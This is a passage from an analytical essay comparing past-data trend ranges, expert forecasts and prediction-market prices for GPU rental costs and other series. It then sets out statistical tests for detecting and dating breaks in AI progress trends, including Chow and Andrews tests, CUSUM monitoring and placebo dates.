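The existing markets are tiny compared with oil futures, which trade more than $70 billion a day. According to Allium, a research firm cited by Roberts, the total volume of GPU contracts up to 27 July was $4.4 million on Kalshi and $285,000 on Polymarket. Traders still held about 517,000 Kalshi contracts, which could pay out about $517,000 in total at most, since each pays no more than $1. On Polymarket, only $125,000 in cash backed the open positions.

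When few people trade, some contract prices go out of date. Suppose a contract on a rental price above $2.50 last traded on Monday at 40 cents. Rental prices then rise, and on Thursday a contract on a price above $3.00 trades at 45 cents. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives a −5% chance of a price between $2.50 and $3.00. An analyst can discard the older price or smooth the curve, but the two methods give different distributions. In some weeks of Armani's series of prices implied by Kalshi, the strikes that traded gave no usable reading.

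A gap between buying and selling prices also makes the estimated variability less certain. Suppose that traders can buy each contract in the invented example for four cents more than its listed price and sell it for four cents less. The true probabilities could then be anywhere between those limits. If the chances of exceeding $2.00, $2.50, $3.00 and $3.50 were 86%, 56%, 24% and 9%, the standard deviation would be $0.57. If they were 94%, 64%, 16% and 1%, it would be $0.41. The first standard deviation is about 40% larger than the second, although the mean is $2.63 in both cases.

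Allium found that two days before a Kalshi GPU contract closed, the price typically differed from the closing price by around 10%. If that refers to the implied rental price, the error is far larger than two days of news could explain. With a yearly standard deviation of 0.43, as in the Polymarket example, a price should typically move by less than 3% in two days. The monthly average that determines the payout of some contracts should be almost fixed by then. Wide gaps between strikes could account for part of the error. With strikes 50 cents apart, estimating the price as the midpoint between two strikes can be off by up to 25 cents, or 10% of $2.50.

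A 10% change in the implied GPU price over a week may therefore be measurement error. We can infer little from the GPU markets about Kalshi's larger ones, such as those on economic data that a Federal Reserve study examined.

### The fall and recovery of H100 prices

Companies can rent an H100 by the hour or under a contract that lasts months or years, and the two prices moved in opposite directions for part of 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, introduces an index of one-year contract prices based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and other market participants. The firm argues that contract prices matter more than hourly prices because most rentals run for at least six months. It also sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has a financial interest in the argument.

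GPUs were scarce in 2023 and 2024. Rental firms later had many spare chips and competed on price, and the price of a one-year H100 contract fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Most observers expected the decline to continue. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, do the same work at much lower cost, so a growing supply of them should have made the H100 less valuable.

Instead, the one-year price passed $2 in late January 2026 and reached $2.35 in March, 38% above its low. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to tight supply and fast-growing demand, especially from AI agents that carry out many steps in a row. Server makers had raised their prices sharply because memory prices surged, so some rental firms delayed or abandoned new installations. AI laboratories were also renewing their H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market. Some customers renewed at the same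 price they had agreed two or three years earlier, so for them the decline had fully reversed.

Prices for one-year contracts reached their low in October 2025, and hourly rental prices reached theirs in the spring of 2026. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which draws on Ornn's data, reports that hourly prices for the H100 and the B200 fell in the first quarter to about 23% below their January levels. The H100 price then stayed fairly steady until it started to rise in early May. The price implied by Kalshi's contracts, which settle on Ornn's index, rose from about $1.70 in March to about $2.75 in mid-August.

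Part of the delay may come from how providers set hourly prices. SemiAnalysis reports that they usually keep a price fixed for a long time and change it only when nearly all their chips are in use or too many stand idle. A shortage then shows up first as a lack of available chips. But fixed prices can't explain a 23% fall, so some rentals must have become cheaper while one-year contracts became more expensive.

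Fixed prices also make estimates of variability unreliable. If a provider leaves its price unchanged for eleven months and raises it by 20% in the twelfth, the standard deviation over the first eleven months is zero. An index of many providers is smoother, but it can still understate variability if they tend to react to the same shortage.

Rental prices for the newer chips swung more widely. The H200's price jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter and then started rising again. Armani reports that both H200 and B200 prices reached highs in late July, and that Ornn's B200 index fell 13% between 20 July and 17 August.

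The setback didn't last, and by late October prices were above their January levels by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. These figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used Ornn's data and whose crypto fund led an investment in Ornn. The Russian article gives increases of 54%, 111% and 143%. It probably mislabelled a different comparison as the rise since January, because Asianet Newsable says prices were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if chips lost value steadily over six years.

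Different measures of the H100's rental price can disagree within the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a transaction index, at $2.74, with a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October. The gap is 29%, almost as large as the H100's whole price rise since January. Joining the two series would therefore create a false jump in the price.

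The share prices of GPU rental firms were a poor guide to rental prices. SemiAnalysis noted that CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN traded near the bottom of their recent range in early 2026, although scarce chips should have raised their profits. In October, rental prices and share prices again moved in opposite directions, as investors worried about the firms' debts and the returns on AI spending.

### Three dates compared

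A simple forecast range from past data requires a trend and a measure of variability. Suppose an H100 is halfway through a six-year life and loses the same dollar amount of value each month. It then loses a third of its remaining value over the next year, a fall of 0.41 in logs. Farmer and Lafond's line relating the variability of technology costs to their rate of decline gives a yearly standard deviation of 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.41 = 0.33. Over five months, the expected price falls by 14%, and the standard deviation is 0.21 because it grows with the square root of time in their random walk model.

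For a B200 a quarter of the way through its life, the same method gives a yearly fall of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21. These inputs come from an accounting rule and other technologies, so a forecaster with several years of monthly rental prices could get a different range. The table shows 95% intervals.

| Starting point | Range from past data | Analysts' view | Market-implied price | What followed |
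|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, one-year H100 contract at $1.70 | $0.96–2.22 by March | A considerable fall | No reading | $2.35 in March |
| March 2026, hourly H100 price of about $1.70 | $0.96–2.22 by August | More likely to rise than fall | About $1.70, near-term only | About $2.75 in mid-August |
| 17 August 2026, hourly B200 price of $6.17 | $4.40–7.28 by year-end | AI correction likely, date unknown | $3.22–9.11 by year-end | Roughly $7.50–9.80 in late October |

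In October 2025, analysts did not expect the price to rise to $2.35 by March, and the range from past data did not include it. Much of the error came from the assumed trend. With the same variability but no expected fall, the range would have been $1.12 to $2.58, which includes the March price. The analysts' view comes from SemiAnalysis's later description of what most people had expected, so it may leave out some dissenters. October was also the lowest point of the series, which makes any forecast of further decline from there look unusually bad. There is no market-implied forecast for October because Armani's Kalshi series begins in March 2026.

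By March, contract prices had already started rising, and SemiAnalysis wrote that rental prices were more likely to keep rising than to fall. It was right about the direction but gave no range. The hourly price started at about $1.70, as the one-year contract price had in October, so the range from past data is the same. This time the price ended above the range, even assuming no expected fall. With the expected fall included, the yearly standard deviation would have had to be 0.50 instead of 0.33 for the 95% interval to reach $2.75. Kalshi's contracts covered weekly and monthly prices, so an implied price of $1.70 in March doesn't show what traders expected for August.

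The August comparison uses the Polymarket distribution. Armani cites research in which European Central Bank staff argued that a correction in the AI boom was likely but that nobody could know when it would come. That research gives no range for rental prices. The late-October price in the table is a rough reconstruction. According to Armani, the implied B200 price had risen by nearly 80% since March, which puts the March price at about $3.40. The January price was probably between that and $4.45, since the first-quarter fall was about 23%. Adding Andreessen Horowitz's 120% to the January range gives a late-October price of roughly $7.50 to $9.80.

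That is above the range from past data but mostly within the Polymarket range. The traders' median of $5.42 implied a 12% fall, which was the wrong direction. But the contracts pay out on the price at the end of December, so a late fall could still make the median accurate.

The traders' wider range may not reflect any special insight. The B200's rental price had just fallen by 13% in four weeks. If four-week changes were typically that large and independent of each other, the standard deviation over the rest of the year would be about 0.31, slightly more than the 0.27 that Polymarket implied. One four-week change is very little data, but a forecaster who relied heavily on the GPU's own recent prices would have reached a similarly wide range without looking at the market.

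## Direct comparisons of the three sources

Three dates are too few to show whether traders' or analysts' ranges for GPU prices are better than ranges based on past data. Energy costs, share indices and inflation have longer records, which researchers have used to compare the sources two at a time.

### Experts and trend models on energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from four statistical models. Researchers had collected the experts' forecasts between 2007 and 2016. Meng, Way and colleagues ran the models as hindcasts from various past years and checked both kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

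Some of the models used Moore's law, under which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk. The others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If a $100 product gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, it should cost $64 after two doublings and $51 after three. A faster roll-out therefore lowers the cost forecast under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

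The models did better than the experts. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, reports that the models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to contain the 2019 cost. The models' medians were also closer to that cost for five of the six technologies. Wider ranges could explain the first result, since experts' ranges were generally narrower when Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, but width can't explain why the models' medians were closer.

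For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both past data and experts were above the actual cost, so both methods underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces.

Six technologies are not much evidence. If each median is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the technologies are independent, at least five of the six medians will be too high about 11% of the time. The same calculation applies to the models' lead over the experts on medians. But the technologies weren't independent, because the same policies can make several of them cheaper. According to CMCC, the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

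Wind power is a more detailed example of both methods missing a change. In 2015, Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, surveyed wind experts about future costs. By 2019–20, costs were below the experts' low-cost estimates, which they had given a 10% chance. Over the previous five years, the cost of onshore wind power had fallen by an average of 35–46% per doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate. Extrapolating a long-term rate of 15%, for example, would predict that a $100 cost falls to $85 after one doubling, but at the recent rate it would fall to about $60.

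Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that experts' forecasts for onshore wind in a later survey were again fairly consistent with the long-term rate. The experts may have been right to discount the recent pace, which Berkeley Lab calls a historical anomaly. Neither their forecasts nor the trend could be used to tell whether the five fast years were a lasting break or a temporary run.

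### Option prices and past volatility

Share indices allow much larger tests because options on them expire every month. The standard method is a regression over many months:

realized volatility = a + b × implied volatility + c × past volatility + error

Implied volatility comes from option prices at the start of the month, past volatility from returns before that date, and realized volatility from returns between that date and the options' expiry. The regression finds the values of a, b and c that fit best.

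If implied volatility is an unbiased forecast and already includes all the information in past returns, a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0. If option sellers also charge a constant risk premium of three points, a becomes −3 while b stays at 1. The forecast is biased but just as informative, because anyone can subtract the three points. If b is 0, option prices add no information beyond past volatility. If c is above 0, past volatility seems to contain information that option prices lack.

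Canina and Figlewski (1993), in *The Informational Content of Implied Volatility*, tested options on the S&P 100 share index, which were then the most actively traded in the United States and so should have been the most likely to give good forecasts. Implied volatility had virtually no correlation with the volatility that followed, and it didn't reflect the information in recent volatility. The result held when they separated the options by maturity and strike price.

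Christensen and Prabhala (1998), in *The relation between implied and realized volatility*, studied options on the same index and found instead that implied volatility predicted future volatility better than past volatility did. In some versions of the regression, past volatility added nothing to implied volatility. They attribute the difference to their longer record, their use of non-overlapping data, and a regime shift around the October 1987 stock market crash that made implied volatility look more biased in earlier work.

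Overlapping data, such as long forecasts issued every month, make a sample look larger than it is. A thousand daily observations of a one-month option cover only about 48 separate months. A regression that spans a break averages the relationships before and after it, and may describe neither.

Noise in the option prices can also make traders look worse informed than they are. Such noise may arise, for example, because the last option trade and the last share trade of a day happen at different times. Suppose traders' expectations are right on average and vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 5 points, but measured implied volatility differs from those expectations by random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. A regression on implied volatility alone would then give a b of 25/(25 + 9), or 0.74, instead of 1. If the regression also includes past volatility, which is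 correlated with what traders expect, its coefficient c can be positive even if traders overlooked nothing, because past volatility helps to correct for the errors in implied volatility.

Later studies mostly agree with Christensen and Prabhala. In their 2003 review, *Forecasting Volatility in Financial Markets*, Poon and Granger counted 34 studies that compared the two forecasts, and implied volatility did better in 26 of them.

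Option prices also tend to give better forecasts when the options trade actively. *The information content of implied volatilities and model-free volatility expectations* (Taylor, Yadav and Zhang, 2009) compared forecasts from option prices and past returns for 149 US companies. One day ahead, a model based on past returns beat option prices for 36% of the companies, but almost never for those with the most actively traded options. Over the remaining life of the options, option prices were more informative for 85% of the companies. This suggests that option prices are useful for forecasting the volatility of Nvidia's share price, since its options trade heavily, but less so for thinly traded contracts on GPU rentals.

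Contracts on economic data may also help to forecast volatility in other markets. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (2026) uses the size of daily price changes in ten series of Kalshi contracts as a signal. It finds useful information in sudden repricing within particular series, but not in the overall trend. With ten series to search, a few successes are weak evidence. Even if none of the series had predictive power, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed at the 5% level, assuming independent tests. The data are also patchy. From January 2023 to March 2026, contracts on a US recession gave 569 usable days, while those on payrolls gave none.

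### Kalshi and professional forecasters

Inflation and unemployment figures come out every month, so traders' and economists' forecasts of the same figures can be scored repeatedly. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi prices since 2022 with Bloomberg's survey of economists and, for the US central bank's interest rate, with futures. The table gives average absolute errors on the day of the announcement, in percentage points.

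| Quantity | Benchmark | Benchmark's error | Error of Kalshi mean | Error of Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | Bloomberg survey | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | Bloomberg survey | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | Bloomberg survey | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |
| Federal funds rate | Futures | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi was about as accurate as the economists. Its only statistically significant advantage was on consumer price inflation, where the error of its median forecast was about 0.02 points smaller. This advantage is uncertain, because Diercks and colleagues made 18 comparisons with the survey, using three Kalshi forecasts, three quantities and two measures of error. Three were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about two.

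The perfect score on the federal funds rate also looks better than it is. The central bank moves the rate in steps, usually of a quarter of a point, so a median can match the new rate exactly, while a mean usually falls between two possible rates. Futures prices only give a mean, and Kalshi's mean was no more accurate than the futures mean. The advantage of Kalshi's median also comes from a single meeting, in September 2024, when traders correctly favoured a half-point cut over a quarter-point cut. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's errors were very similar to those of professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

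For a forecaster who needs a range, the calibration of Kalshi's whole distribution matters more. Diercks and colleagues used the probability integral transform to test the distributions from 28 days before each announcement and from the day itself. The results were consistent with good calibration for the federal funds rate and for inflation excluding food and energy. For consumer price inflation and unemployment, the p-values were between 0.03 and 0.06, mainly because low outcomes occurred more often than the distributions implied. The distributions therefore gave too much probability to high outcomes, which fits a risk premium on contracts that pay out in bad times. Diercks and colleagues still consider the distributions fairly well calibrated.

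Traders and economists differed more on extreme outcomes. For 2025, Kalshi prices implied much higher probabilities of inflation above 4% and of a shrinking economy than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists state probabilities each quarter. Diercks and colleagues suggest that risk premiums or differences between small investors and professionals may explain the gap. Contracts on extreme outcomes also trade little, and Diercks and colleagues carry over the last price on days without a trade, so the market probabilities of these outcomes can be out of date.

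The width of Kalshi's distributions responded sensibly to news. The variance of the expected federal funds rate usually fell after an inflation release, and fell most when inflation matched economists' forecasts. It rose when the central bank's statement implied unexpectedly tight policy. A quarterly survey would miss most of these changes.

Good results on economic data don't guarantee good results elsewhere. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) cites a counterexample from earlier work in which prediction markets did not clearly beat simple benchmarks.

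### Options and prediction markets in the 2024 election

In *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Saiegh argues that prediction markets were too volatile before the vote and that stock options gave better forecasts. He used options on the S&P 500 share index to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning on each of the last 23 trading days before the result.

The method compares options whose life includes the day after the election with options whose life doesn't. Saiegh assumes that a Trump victory would change government policy and move share prices, while a victory for the incumbent party would not. A higher implied volatility for the first set of options should therefore mean a better chance for Trump. With σ₁ as the volatility of the options that include the day after the election and σ₂ as that of the others, his formula is

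probability of a Trump victory = N((σ₁ − σ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

N(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If σ₁ is 20% and σ₂ is 18%, the formula gives Trump a 53% chance.

| Source | Final forecast for Trump | Standard deviation of daily forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 options | 57.7% | 2.3 points |
| Polymarket | 62.7% | 5.2 points |
| Kalshi | 58.6% | 4.6 points |
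| PredictIt | 54.0% | 3.3 points |
| Iowa Electronic Markets | 54.7% | 1.8 points |
| The Economist's model | 43.0% | 3.9 points |

Polymarket had the best final forecast in the table, because Trump won and its 62.7% was the highest probability of that outcome. Saiegh instead judges the options most accurate because their final 57.7% was close to Trump's 58% share of the electoral votes. That compares a chance of winning with a share of the votes, and a candidate who is certain to get 58% of the electoral votes has a 100% chance of winning. This one election is very little evidence that either source is more accurate.

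The option-based forecast varies little partly because of its formula. If the two volatilities are equal, the formula gives Trump a 50% chance, although Saiegh interprets equal volatilities as a sign that traders expect the incumbent party to win. If σ₁ is many times larger than σ₂, the fraction approaches 1, and N(1) is only 84%. With σ₂ at 18%, σ₁ would have to reach 61% before the formula gave Trump a 75% chance. Because the forecast can only move between 50% and 84%, and needs very large changes in volatility to approach the upper limit, it will nearly always look stable.

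A high standard deviation doesn't prove excess volatility either. Polymarket's probability ranged from 49.65% to 66.65% over 23 days. A forecast that climbed steadily from the lower figure to the higher in that time would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, the same as Polymarket's. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, its movement would be about 0.001 while its uncertainty would fall by 0.028, so it would have moved too little, not too much. Polymarket's real path was less smooth, but only the day-to-day changes can show whether it moved too much. The Iowa market's forecast varied less than the one from options.

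### What AI measures lack

None of these studies compares past data, forecasters and market prices on the same measure of AI capability. The comparison of GPU rental prices includes all three, but rental prices don't measure capability.

The energy results are probably the most relevant to AI capability, because they also concern technological progress, with few data points and occasional changes of pace. They suggest that experts' ranges may be too narrow for forecasts several years ahead. They are less informative about one-year forecasts, where the AI Digest's respondents did reasonably well. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasters overestimated growth in computing performance, so forecasters do not always underestimate progress.

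The results on implied volatility apply directly to chip-makers' shares. Anyone with several years of Nvidia option prices could run the same regression. No comparable regression is possible for the ECI or the time horizon without options on them. The Taylor study also gives a reason to expect less accurate forecasts from any new market in its early years, when few people trade.

Kalshi's economic contracts had two advantages that would be hard to match in contracts on AI. First, they were heavily traded. Volume in contracts on a single central bank meeting came close to 100 million, while Kalshi's GPU contracts trade thinly. Second, they were based on official figures that came out regularly and had stable definitions. METR, by contrast, publishes its time horizons irregularly, and a contract on them could pay out because METR changed its method.

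GPU contracts are better suited to direct comparison because some of them settle every month. This would slowly build a record of twelve outcomes a year for each chip, although the prices of different chips tend to move together.

Even a fair comparison requires many outcomes. Suppose one source's 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes, while another's contain only 60%. If the two sources' misses are unrelated, about 80 independent outcomes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many would take 20 years for a measure with one new value a quarter. Comparing interval scores would take fewer outcomes, because the scores use more information from each forecast. Researchers could save more time by scoring many measures at once, as long as they record the range from past data on the same day that forecasters and traders give theirs.

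## How a break is detected and dated

When outcomes keep falling outside a forecaster's intervals on the same side, either the intervals were too narrow or the trend has changed. Most methods for detecting and dating such a change compare a single trend line with a broken one.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, checks for a break at a known date. The analyst fits one straight line to the whole series, then separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even when there is no break, so the result depends on how much better they fit.

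Let S₀ be the sum of the squared distances from the single line, and S₁ the same sum for the two lines. With T observations,

F = [(S₀ − S₁) / 2] / [S₁ / (T − 4)]

The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, where the extra coefficients are the second line's intercept and slope. The denominator estimates the variance of the noise, and uses T − 4 because two lines have four coefficients.

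The series below is the invented slope-break series from the first section, with one more month and small errors added. The true slope doubles from 1 to 2 after month 4.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100.3 | 100.4 | 102.0 | 103.6 | 103.7 | 106.3 | 107.4 | 110.0 | 112.6 | 113.7 |

The single line gives S₀ = 6.95, and two lines split after month 4 give S₁ = 1.80, so F = (5.15/2) / (1.80/6) = 8.6. If the slope had never changed, F would exceed 5.14 5% of the time and 8.6 about 2% of the time. This is good evidence of a break if the analyst chose the date in advance. With errors twice as large, F would be 2.1, too small to distinguish the doubled slope from chance.

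These probabilities assume that the errors are independent. In many series, high values come in runs, and a run can look like a new trend. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) tests whether global warming has sped up. Allowing for the persistence of monthly temperatures raises the threshold for the test statistic from the usual 1.96 to about 2.5. The problem is worse if shocks accumulate, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, because the series can move far from any line even if its trend has not broken. In that case, an analyst should test whether the average monthly change differs before and after the suspected break date.

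### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows when the break happened, so the analyst tries many dates. The ten-month example has five possible splits if each side must contain at least three months.

| Last month before the split | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3.8 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

F is largest for a split after month 3, not after month 4. Without its error, the value for month 4 would lie on both the old line and the new one, so the data can't distinguish between the two dates.

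Four of the five values exceed 5.14, but that threshold is for a single date chosen in advance. The largest of many F values will be higher than a typical one, even in a series with no break. Andrews (1993) works out how much higher in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The ordinary theory of the F test does not apply because the break date exists as a parameter only if there is a break. Andrews's corrected table of thresholds, published in 2003, gives these values of F for a break in two coefficients.

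| Dates searched | Midpoint only | Middle 10% | Middle 50% | Middle 70% | Middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.4 |

If a long series had no break, an analyst who searched its middle 70% for one but kept the ordinary threshold of 3.0 would still find one about 40% of the time.

The table is for long series and regressions without a trend term. For a short series with a trend, simulation gives a safer threshold. The analyst generates thousands of series with a constant trend and realistic errors, runs the same search on each, and sets the threshold at the value that the largest F exceeds in only 5% of them.

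Searches for a break leave out the ends of the record because a line fitted to a few points can have almost any slope. This excludes the most recent dates, which are the most interesting to someone watching AI progress. If the search covers the middle 70% of a three-year monthly record, it can't place a break in the last five months.

A series can also have several breaks. Bai and Perron (1995, journal version 1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, try every way of cutting the record into a given number of segments and keep the cuts that leave the smallest sum of squared errors. To choose the number of breaks, they test one break against none, then two against one, and so on, with thresholds that allow for the search. They also show that the error in an estimated break date, counted in observations, does not shrink as the record gets longer. The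 estimate is more precise when the break is larger or the data are less noisy, but ten more years of data far from the break barely improve it.

### Penalties for complexity and errors on later data

Information criteria choose between trends by adding a penalty for each parameter to a measure of fit. If S is the sum of squared errors and q the number of parameters, the two most common are

AIC = T ln(S/T) + 2q

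BIC = T ln(S/T) + q ln T

A lower value of either criterion is better. In the example, a single line has two parameters, and a broken line has five, counting the date. The best split lowers the first term by 10 × ln(6.95/1.62) = 14.6. The penalty rises by 6 under AIC and by 6.9 under BIC, so the broken line does better under both criteria. But ten observations are few for five parameters, and with the usual correction to AIC for short series, the single line does better. BIC's penalty grows with the length of the record, so using BIC gives fewer breaks than using AIC in long series.

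A more direct method is to fit each curve to the data up to some date and compare their errors on later data. This can give a different answer from the criteria. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares an S-curve with a straight line that has a floor and a ceiling, as models of how benchmark scores depend on capability. AIC and BIC both favoured the S-curve by 18 points, but the straight line had a slightly lower average squared error (0.0095 against 0.0098). The paper concludes that the two did about equally well in cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest. Ordinary cross-validation is not enough for finding breaks, though, because it fits the curve to data on both sides of the hidden points.

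Even when a break is real, a forecast that allows for it can be less accurate than one that ignores it. Suppose a series has 16 quarterly changes before a slope break and four after it. An average of all 20 is biased towards the old pace, while an average of the last four is unbiased but noisier. In Farmer and Lafond's model without autocorrelation, discarding the old data reduces the expected squared error only if the average change has shifted by more than 0.56 standard deviations. The ECI's quarterly gains in 2024 and 2025 had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the shift would have to exceed about 1.4 points a quarter, which is more than a third of the ECI's average gain.

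### Monitoring a series as data arrive

A forecaster who wants early warning of a break can add up forecast errors as they come in. Econometricians have used such cumulative sums (CUSUM) since at least 1975, the year of a test by Brown, Durbin and Evans that Bai and Perron mention.

Suppose the ECI's frontier series gains 3.9 points a quarter on average, as in 2024 and 2025, and a forecaster wants to know quickly if the pace doubles to 7.8. Each quarter she takes the gain, subtracts 5.85 (the midpoint between the two paces) and adds the result to a running total. If the total is negative, she resets it to zero. At the old pace the total keeps falling back to zero, while at the new pace it grows by about two points a quarter. With the alarm set at 5 points, quarterly gains of 4, 8 and 9 points take the total to 0, 2.15 and 5.3, and the third gain triggers the alarm.

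Choosing a threshold means trading detection speed against false alarms. A standard approximation gives these averages for independent, normally distributed gains with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

| Alarm threshold | Time until a false alarm | Delay after the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 5 years | 6 months |
| 5 points | 27 years | 10 months |
| 7.5 points | 135 years | 14 months |

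Each step up in the threshold adds only four months of delay and makes false alarms about five times rarer, but the forecaster can rely on these figures only if they know the standard deviation. If it is really 5 points, which seven quarters of data can't rule out, the 5-point threshold gives a false alarm about every two years instead of every 27.

Rerunning an ordinary test whenever new data arrive also raises the chance of a false alarm. Vera-Valdés ran the same test for faster warming on 432 overlapping records, all starting in 1970 and each a month longer than the last, and used a corrected threshold to account for all 432 tests. In three of the five temperature datasets, the corrected test detected an acceleration six to seven and a half years later than the uncorrected one, and in the other two it detected none.

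If the acceleration is real, the corrected test detects it late. Earlier research that Vera-Valdés cites puts its start in 2013 or 2014, but the corrected test, using a curve whose acceleration fades over time, first detected it in 2023 or 2024. Removing known sources of noise helps more than adjusting the threshold. Without controls for El Niño and solar activity, corrected tests using either of the study's two fixed curve shapes found no acceleration in any dataset.

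### A test on simulated AI progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests one detection rule on simulated data. The researchers generated a series of models whose capability grew at a steady rate, which then increased by a known factor. A typical setup had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated capabilities from the scores, much as the ECI does, and fitted a broken line to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

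With moderate noise, the rule detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Detection took 4.1 times as long when noise was four times the baseline as when it was half the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration, from twofold to eightfold, made little difference.

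The simulation may somewhat overstate how quickly an acceleration can be detected. The formula in the paper's appendix adds random noise to capabilities before the acceleration but not after it. If the simulation followed this formula, the new trend was unrealistically easy to see, but the formula may just contain an error.

The rule raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when there was no break, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. One likely reason is that it compares two slopes without allowing for the uncertainty in each. A few good models in a short final segment can double the slope by chance. On real data, the rule placed a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just under its threshold of 2. The researchers call their method ad hoc and recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

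Bayes' rule shows how much such an alarm should change a forecaster's mind. The calculation also needs the chance of an alarm when progress really has accelerated, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose it is 90%. If the forecaster initially gives an acceleration a 10% chance, the probability after an alarm is

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 21%

| False-alarm rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
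|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 87% |
| 38% | 21% | 70% |
| 54% | 16% | 63% |

A forecaster who starts with a 10% probability that progress has accelerated should therefore still think, after a typical alarm, that it probably has not. Even a rule that never missed an acceleration would raise the probability after an alarm only from 21% to 23%, because false alarms would be just as common. The absence of an alarm is more informative. At the average false-alarm rate, it lowers a starting probability of 10% to about 2% and one of 50% to 14%, although these figures depend heavily on the assumed 90% detection rate.

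A second alarm a month later would add much less evidence of a break than the first, since both come from nearly the same data. Evidence from a different kind of measure, such as AI companies' revenue, would be more useful.

### Smooth acceleration that looks like a break

A significant F statistic shows that a single straight line fits badly, but not that anything happened on a particular date. Vera-Valdés proves that if a trend accelerates smoothly, a break test will almost certainly report a break once the record is long enough.

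A smooth curve can produce a very large F statistic even though it has no break. Suppose a measure follows an exact quadratic curve with no noise, so its pace rises by the same amount every month. Over 40 months, the best broken line has a sixteenth of the squared error of a single line, and F is about 270. The best date for the split is exactly halfway through the record, whatever happened that month.

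An analyst can check for a false break by repeating the search on records that end at different times. If the record grows by two years, the false break moves a year later, while a real one stays roughly where it was.

Forecasts depend on whether the trend is a broken line, which implies a new constant pace, or a curve, which implies that the pace will keep rising. Analysts can test for a curve by adding a term such as t² or t × ln(t) to a straight line, where t is time. Vera-Valdés did this with five temperature datasets, and both curves fitted all five better than a constant rate of warming. BIC improved by 30 to 84 points with t × ln(t) and by 41 to 106 with t². The two curves differed by only 8 to 22 points.

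Even that gap matters little over the observed period, but extended to 2050, the first curve gives warming of 0.27–0.31°C a decade and the second 0.35–0.42°C. The data show that warming has sped up, but they don't establish which curve it follows, because the curves' 95% confidence bands still overlap at every date.

An uneven scale, like the one Fithian found for time horizons, could also bend a trend and produce a significant F.

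### Placebo dates

People often test for a break at a date they already consider important, such as the release of a famous model. If the test is significant, they may conclude that the release caused the change. In the ten-month example, testing for a break after month 6 gives an F of 6.3, above the ordinary threshold of 5.14, although the slope changed two months earlier.

To check a suspected break, an analyst can run the same test on placebo dates, when nothing important happened, and see whether the suspected date stands out. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, did this for AI patents and Google searches about AI in the United States. For each month of 2022, they took the 12 months before and the 12 months after, and compared one model for the whole period with separate models for each half. Four of the months contained a milestone, and the other eight served as placebos.

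| Milestone | Month | Score | Rank by score, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | April | 0.13 | 2 |
| White House AI Bill of Rights | October | −1.66 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion | August | −3.13 | 9 |
| ChatGPT | November | −3.71 | 11 |

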